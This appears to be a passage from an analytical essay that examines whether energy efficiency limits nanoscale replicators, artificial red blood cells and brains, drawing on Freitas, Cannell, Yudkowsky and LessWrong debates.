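The fast replicator uses 10,000 times as much power, yet it would warm the water next to it by only about 0.03 °C. But if it had to burn sugar with oxygen dissolved from the air, the oxygen would diffuse in about 60 times too slowly. It would need a fuel that reacts without oxygen, or a much richer oxygen supply.

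In a tank that holds a kilogram of replicators, with cooling water that removes 42 kilowatts of heat (a litre a second, warmed by 10 °C), the fast replicators reach the cooling limit when they weigh 0.42 grams in total. After that they can add only 0.42 grams a second, however many there are, and they fill the tank in about 40 minutes. The frugal ones take about 14 hours to fill an identical tank.

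The fast replicators fill an empty tank sooner, but once both tanks are full, the frugal ones make more than twice as much. The frugal replicators then produce a gram a second, still well below their cooling limit of 4.2 grams a second.

A machine may not be able to run a thousand times faster for only ten times the energy. Losses from drag rise in proportion to speed, so this would require a different design. Freitas estimated that the smallest self-contained assembler would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. Moving its arms a hundred times faster might reduce this to one second, but he thought the extra heat probably made that unachievable. Higher temperatures also cause more errors. In one example, a force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin and 3% of the time at 500 kelvin.

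Some proposed replicators would be extremely wasteful. Freitas and Merkle calculate that an assembler they designed would use about 4 to 15 billion joules per kilogram copied, roughly 80 to 300 times their figure for *E. coli*. With a good supply of fuel and coolant, that might be acceptable. But 1 gram of these assemblers, spread in a film over a square metre that receives 200 watts of sunlight, would need at least 5 to 21 hours to copy itself even if it used all the light.

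### Is energy the dominant constraint on replicators?

The examples above suggest that whether energy is the dominant constraint, as Cannell assumed, depends on where a replicator operates and how many others share its energy and cooling.

His premise certainly holds in some places. Freitas puts the power density of living systems at 10² to 10⁶ watts per cubic metre and that of nanomachine designs at 10⁵ to 10⁹. Natural radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre. Even a nanomachine at the low end of that range would need the radioactive heat from more than 300 billion times its own volume of rock. A replicator powered by that heat would have to use energy extremely sparingly, and its top speed would hardly matter.

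Energy limits the output of *E. coli* much less in a rich broth, where the cells release partly used fuel as acetate. If energy were the dominant constraint, natural selection should favour cells that used all their fuel. Bacteria must also survive long periods of scarcity, when energy may well be the limit, but a designer could keep a factory constantly supplied.

The premise also has to concern the kind of efficiency that limits output. A replicator short of sunlight needs to turn more of the light it receives into new material, and one that is overheating needs to release less heat per kilogram built. Evidence that cells copy DNA with little energy doesn't show how well they do either.

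### The energy needed to make diamond

Mikola Lysenko, a LessWrong user, separately argued that energy is the bottleneck because machines made of diamond would take far more energy to build than proteins assembled from ready-made parts. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes about 390 kilojoules per mole, or 33 megajoules per kilogram. Lysenko calculated that converting even 1% of the carbon dioxide in the air would take all the sunlight reaching the Earth for thousands of years.

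The energy per mole is right, but the estimated time is far too long. Lysenko assumed 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide, while Freitas's figure for the carbon in the atmosphere corresponds to about 4 × 10¹⁶ moles. With that figure and Lysenko's 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, converting all the carbon dioxide would take about two days at 100% efficiency. With 1% of the sunlight and 5% efficiency, it would take about 11 years. The estimate sets a minimum time, which depends mostly on how much sunlight the machines can collect.

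Freitas calculated how long a machine of 1 micrometre radius that builds itself from air would take to gather both its atoms and its energy. Lysenko also complained, incorrectly, that Freitas had based copying times only on gathering atoms. Gathering enough carbon would take about 3.4 hours, and gathering enough solar energy would take 3 to 15 hours. Either could limit copying speed, so doubling the machine's energy efficiency might not speed up copying much unless the machine also collected carbon faster.

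The energy requirement also depends on the raw material. Another LessWrong user asked why a designer would start with carbon dioxide when fossil fuels and plastics were available. The energy figures support the objection. Making diamond from carbon dioxide stores 33 megajoules per kilogram, whereas converting sugar into diamond and water would release about 7 megajoules of free energy per kilogram of diamond. A real process would still use energy to drive and control the reactions, but the second law would not require any of that energy to come from outside.

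### Bringing in more energy

In the LessWrong discussion about whether biology finds the best possible designs, one participant told Cannell that he was assuming nobody could use more energy. Cannell replied that this had nothing to do with the thermodynamic efficiency of cells. He was right, because extra fuel doesn't make a cell more efficient. But extra fuel can raise the energy limit on output, so his reply doesn't support the claim that efficiency limits what nanomachines could do.

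In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimated that a one-gigawatt power station could run 100 million human-level AIs if each used 10 watts, about as much as a brain. A reader pointed out that this would require no improvement on the brain's efficiency. Cannell answered that such hardware was a long way off and that current chips needed far more power. His answer concerns how soon engineers could build these machines, not a physical limit on their total output.

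Extra energy isn't always available. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of breaking down Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram. If the rock has a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, perfectly efficient machines under a permanent overhead Sun could break down a layer about 9.5 metres deep each year. Since the machines are already assumed to be perfectly efficient, they could go faster only if more energy were brought in.

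The essay considers doing this with giant mirrors or power stations in orbit, which would require large structures and not just nanomachines. A commenter suggested that nanomachines could build larger power sources, which could supply more builders. The commenter saw waste heat as the harder problem, and the essay's writer agreed. When energy is plentiful, cooling can become the limit on output, which makes efficiency matter again.

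Binder's analysis shows how much efficiency matters when energy is the tightest constraint on a whole economy. The time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it limits how fast it can grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is 10 days, and a system of such panels can grow by at most a tenth per day. Present-day solar panels have a payback time of about a year. Binder sketches a much lighter system, designed to last only one year, that would have a payback time of about 10 days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission.

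Most of this improvement comes from using less material rather than less energy per kilogram. If factories could make every material with the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would fall only from about 10 days to 3. In a model of the present US economy with robots in place of workers, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

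Binder thinks advanced nanotechnology would face similar limits if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, so its energy supply would still take weeks to double. If the machines could do everything locally, the thickness of their solar panels would become the main constraint, and Binder could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

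## Inferring low efficiency from low capability

Cannell argued from the low energy use of cells that nobody could build much better machines. Conversely, some of his opponents treat the weakness or slowness of living things as a sign that they waste energy. The clearest example is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its claim that organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength" rests mostly on evidence about strength, speed and capacity, with very little about energy.

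### What the supplement compares

The first two columns below come from the supplement. The third adds what other sources say about energy.

| Comparison | What it measures | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds in diamond and the forces that fold proteins | Bond energy, at least 10 times higher in diamond | No figure |
| Aircraft and birds | Cargo 10,000 times as heavy, speed over 10 times as high | An albatross is 2–8 times as efficient as a Boeing 747 |
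| Transistors and neurons | Switching speed, tens of millions of times higher in transistors | By Cannell's estimate, a 2021 graphics chip uses 30 times as much power as a brain for similar computation |
| Artificial and natural red blood cells | Oxygen delivered per unit of volume, 236 times as much | No figure |
| A giraffe's throat nerve and a direct route | Signal delay, 10–20 times longer in the giraffe | No figure |

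In the two rows with energy figures, the faster machine is less efficient, so an aircraft's speed can't show that birds waste energy.

Biology also leads on some measures of capability. DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms, and according to the supplement, computers have not yet reached that density. The supplement also accepts that some organisms copy themselves faster than Drexler's factories, which would do so hourly.

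Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and Merkle analysed a computer that would release 10,000 times less heat per operation than the book's estimate. But this compares one hypothetical machine with another, not with a cell.

A footnote even counts against the general claim, describing the three known molecular wheels (ATP synthase and the rotors that drive two kinds of microbial tail) as "incredibly thermodynamically efficient". The claim might still hold for whole organisms, since life stores only a tiny share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but showing that would take measurements of energy, not of diamond's hardness.

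The supplement also argues that poor designs are to be expected in general, because evolution is slow and can't plan. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes 768 generations to spread. That is several thousand years for giraffes, but the same formula gives about 11 days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. Lack of time is therefore a better explanation for the giraffe's nerve than for any flaw in a bacterium's basic machinery. The second reason, that small mutations can't reach every design, applies to both. It is a reason to think better designs may exist, but it doesn't show whether they would save energy or have some other advantage.

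### Bonds and materials

A carbon–carbon bond in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule, or 120 kBT, roughly what six ATP molecules release. The supplement argues that evolution favoured the much weaker forces that hold proteins in their folded shape because they let a mutation change a protein slightly without ruining it.

The LessWrong writer bhauth disputes much of this reasoning in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply to a comment in which Yudkowsky made a similar case. A bond's strength differs from its energy because strength depends on how steeply the energy rises as the bond stretches. The strength of a material also isn't determined by the strength of its bonds, because large pieces usually break at cracks and flaws. The supplement is partly consistent with this, since it attributes diamond's advantage over wood to the density and regularity of diamond's bonds.

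Strength also has several meanings. A large diamond resists pressure very well but shatters more easily than some protein materials. Spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than steel for the same volume, and the load-bearing fibres in wood can be stronger than steel for the same mass. Diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, less than a hundredth of the strength Drexler projected for his factory's products.

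One reader answered that nanotechnology could avoid the flaws by controlling a material's fine structure. Bond strength would then become the limit, and diamond-like materials would have a large advantage. That seems right about what physics allows, and it supports the supplement's claim about strength.

The absence of diamond bones is weaker evidence. Bone forms from calcium and phosphate ions, which dissolve in water and which proteins can carry. Growing diamond means attaching carbon to atoms that already have three neighbours. This requires highly reactive intermediates, which bhauth thinks enzymes cannot stabilise. If so, evolution's machines belong to a class of designs that can't make diamond, and evolution didn't overlook an easy improvement. An engineer would first have to find a design outside that class.

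None of this shows that protein machines waste energy. Stiffer parts would allow higher efficiency in some designs, including the muscle motors that Vilfan and Šarlah modelled. But ATP synthase is made of soft protein and is about 90% efficient.

### An artificial red blood cell

The supplement's most detailed example is the design for an artificial red blood cell in *Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002). The cell would be a hollow sphere 1 micrometre across, built from 18 billion atoms, with separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. Rotors on its surface, powered by blood sugar, would pick up molecules one at a time and push them into the tanks, while a small computer controlled the loading and unloading.

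Freitas estimated that a wall of flawless diamond or sapphire could safely bear a stress of 100,000 atmospheres. The tanks would hold gas at only 1,000 atmospheres, leaving a hundredfold safety margin. A natural red cell holds as much oxygen as the same volume of gas at 0.51 atmospheres.

The pressure is therefore about 2,000 times as high, but the gain in capacity is smaller. By Freitas's figures, oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres is only about half as dense as an ideal gas would be. The oxygen tank also fills less than a quarter of the device. After both corrections, the artificial cell holds about 240 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red cells, close to Freitas's figure of 236.

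Freitas describes 236 as the ratio of oxygen delivered to the tissues, but it seems to be the ratio of oxygen stored. A red cell normally releases a quarter of its oxygen each time it circulates, whereas the artificial cell could release all of it. Counting only the oxygen that reaches the tissues would raise the ratio to roughly 900.

A dose of less than 6 cubic centimetres of fluid, half of it artificial cells, could do the work of all the red cells in a person's body. With a litre, a person at rest could go 3.8 hours without breathing. These are large gains in capacity. The supplement describes the cells as delivering oxygen "hundreds of times more efficiently", which is fair in everyday English because the same volume does more, but this is not a measure of energy efficiency.

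On energy, the natural cell may well be better. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, picks it up in the lungs, where it is plentiful, and releases it where it is scarce, so the exchange needs no fuel. The artificial cell has to compress its oxygen. For an ideal gas, the minimum work per molecule at pressure p is

kBT ln(p/p₀),

where p₀ is the pressure of the oxygen in the lungs, about an eighth of an atmosphere. Averaged over the filling of an empty tank, this comes to about 8 kBT per molecule, or 50 picojoules for all 1.5 billion molecules.

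Freitas says that one of the device's twelve power plants, which produces 0.3 picowatts, could fill the tank in ten seconds, but it would supply only 3 picojoules in that time. The design would need more power or would have to recover energy from the carbon dioxide it releases, which its reversible rotors might allow. Even without recovery, the body could supply 8 kBT per molecule, because burning sugar releases about 180 kBT for each oxygen molecule used. Like the aircraft, the artificial cell would then have far more capacity but use more energy.

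Heat could still become a problem at large doses. If all twelve power plants in one device jammed at full power, they would release 7.3 picowatts of heat, which the blood would easily absorb. But a litre of the fluid contains 954 trillion devices, which would together release 7 kilowatts if they all jammed this way, about 70 times what a resting person produces.

The calculation gives good reason to think that red cells are far from the physical limit on oxygen storage. But it depends on the tank's walls having almost no flaws. At the strength of the diamond films that bhauth cites, the hundredfold safety margin would fall to between twofold and fourfold. A much smaller piece of diamond would probably be stronger than those films, but nobody has built such a tank, or the rotors, power plants and computer.

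In 2002 Freitas thought such devices might become possible in 10 to 30 years. The oxygen carriers researchers actually make are much simpler particles. *Recent advances in micro-sized oxygen carriers inspired by red blood cells* (2023) describes efforts to make these particles more like natural cells, whose shape, mechanical properties and low friction help them work well in the bloodstream. A replacement that held far more oxygen would still have to match the natural cell in those respects.

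According to the supplement, Freitas's exact design might not work, but the failure of one design doesn't rule out every other. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about capacity.

### How far the brain is from its limit

The dispute over brains started with a claim about energy efficiency. In the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. Yudkowsky added that this made the brain about two millionths as efficient as ATP synthase.

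Comparing the efficiency of ATP synthase with that of the brain mixes two definitions. The efficiency of ATP synthase is the share of free energy that it stores. The brain's efficiency is its energy use relative to the minimum needed for some amount of computation, and that minimum depends on what counts as one operation and which devices could perform it.

Cannell chose a minimum of 0.1 to 1 electronvolts for a practical operation, much higher than the Landauer limit of 0.02 electronvolts. In *Brain Efficiency*, sending a bit along a wire takes that much energy per nanometre, which gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

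Synapses, the connections between neurons, need about as much. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies two numbers by letting charged particles through. The particle count is noisy, so a precise answer needs many particles, roughly 100,000 to match 8-bit digital arithmetic. The brain uses about 10 watts, and Cannell concluded that it was within about a factor of ten of its limit, given its size.

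The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that these limits apply only to particular devices. A computer doesn't have to multiply by counting particles. By DaemonicSigil's reading, Cannell's method uses about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication, whereas the Landauer limit for the same step done digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Thermodynamics also sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and braking could in principle recover the energy that set it moving.

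Changing the baseline in Cannell's estimate brings it roughly into line with Yudkowsky's, which suggests that the two sides disagree mostly about which machines to compare the brain with. Cannell's minimum for the synapses is 0.1 to 1 watt. Replacing 6,000 electronvolts with 0.32 reduces it to between 5 and 50 microwatts, and a 10-watt brain uses 200,000 to 2 million times that. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within this range, though he may have calculated it differently.

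Cannell replied that the Landauer limit applies only to an erasure that takes infinitely long or fails half the time. The point about time is correct, although an erasure can come close to the limit without being very slow, as the vibrating beam showed. The point about errors is wrong. An erasure that fails half the time leaves the bit random, so it doesn't have to dissipate any energy. The limit of kBT ln 2 is the minimum for an erasure that almost always succeeds.

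Cannell's stronger reply was that the analysis covered only conventional computers, which throw away the energy that represents a bit whenever they erase it. Brains and ordinary chips both work this way. Machines that recover most of that energy might never be practical at room temperature, and few people were working on them. When another reader said that the term "thermodynamic efficiency limits" was misleading, Cannell agreed that "limits for conventional computation" would be better.

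The same reader thought Cannell's conclusions about AI required the stronger claim. Cannell disagreed, comparing the situation to a warning that a planned nuclear test would set the atmosphere on fire. Refuting the warning requires showing only that this test won't do it, not that no future technology could. This is a good defence of a forecast about AI in the next few years, but it doesn't support the claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that no superintelligence could greatly improve on the efficiency of cells unless it could "rewrite the laws of physics".

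Yudkowsky's argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also has a gap, because it moves from the energy cost of pumping ions to the quality of the brain's software, which he expects to be less than 1% efficient. A brain could run excellent algorithms on wasteful hardware, or poor ones on hardware close to the physical limit. Yudkowsky warns against this kind of reasoning elsewhere in the essay. He says that although the brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody should conclude that an AI will need 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently.

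### A slow brain on ten watts

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. Cannell says the brain's slowness is "probably efficient for its given energy budget", so it may not be a sign of bad design.

If each operation already uses close to the minimum energy, power rises in proportion to speed. Cannell calculated what would happen if a machine with as many connections as a brain ran faster.

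| Operations per second at each connection | Power | Heat through each square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 W | 1 kW |
| 1 million | 10 kW | 1 MW |
| 1 billion | 10 MW | 1 GW |

A designer limited to 10 watts can build a large memory that works slowly or a small one that works quickly. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is better for learning, since an animal has to store a lifetime of experience. The brain may therefore be slow because it uses its limited energy efficiently, and it would be a mistake to infer from its low speed that it wastes energy.

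However, the argument depends on the resource budget. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which reports on a prize for checking Cannell's analysis, describes the claim as putting the brain at a fundamental physical frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. Cannell's own conclusion covers only conventional machines with 10 watts of power, a certain amount of cooling and about as much experience as a person gets in a lifetime.

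A reader of DaemonicSigil's essay pointed out that the calories our ancestors could find limited the brain's energy supply, and the width of the birth canal limited its size. An engineer faces neither limit. At 10 kilowatts, Cannell's machine would think a thousand times as fast as a brain while using the same energy per thought. At the price Cannell gave for electricity and cooling, it would cost about $20,000 a year to run, or $20 for each year's worth of human thinking.

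Cooling that machine would be hard but probably not impossible. Boiling water can remove about a megawatt per square metre, and Cannell's figure for the brain's surface area is low, since a sphere with the brain's volume has about five times that area.

Cannell also used cooling to explain why the brain isn't smaller. Shrinking it tenfold in each direction at the same power would heat it to about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. Another reader objected that blood cools real brains, while air or liquid cools chips. The shrunken brain would have to shed about 100 kilowatts per square metre, a tenth of what boiling water can remove. Cannell answered, correctly, that active cooling uses extra energy, but an engineer might again accept that.

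Other readers asked why a superintelligence couldn't build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied that a million graphics chips would cost over $100 billion, and that Nvidia was then making fewer than 100,000 of its best ones a year. This was a serious manufacturing obstacle in 2023, but making more chips doesn't require making them more efficient.

Cannell did not think the brain's efficiency would keep AI at a human level. He wrote that the biggest effect of digital minds would probably come from "just raw speed", which he expected them to get by using much more power.
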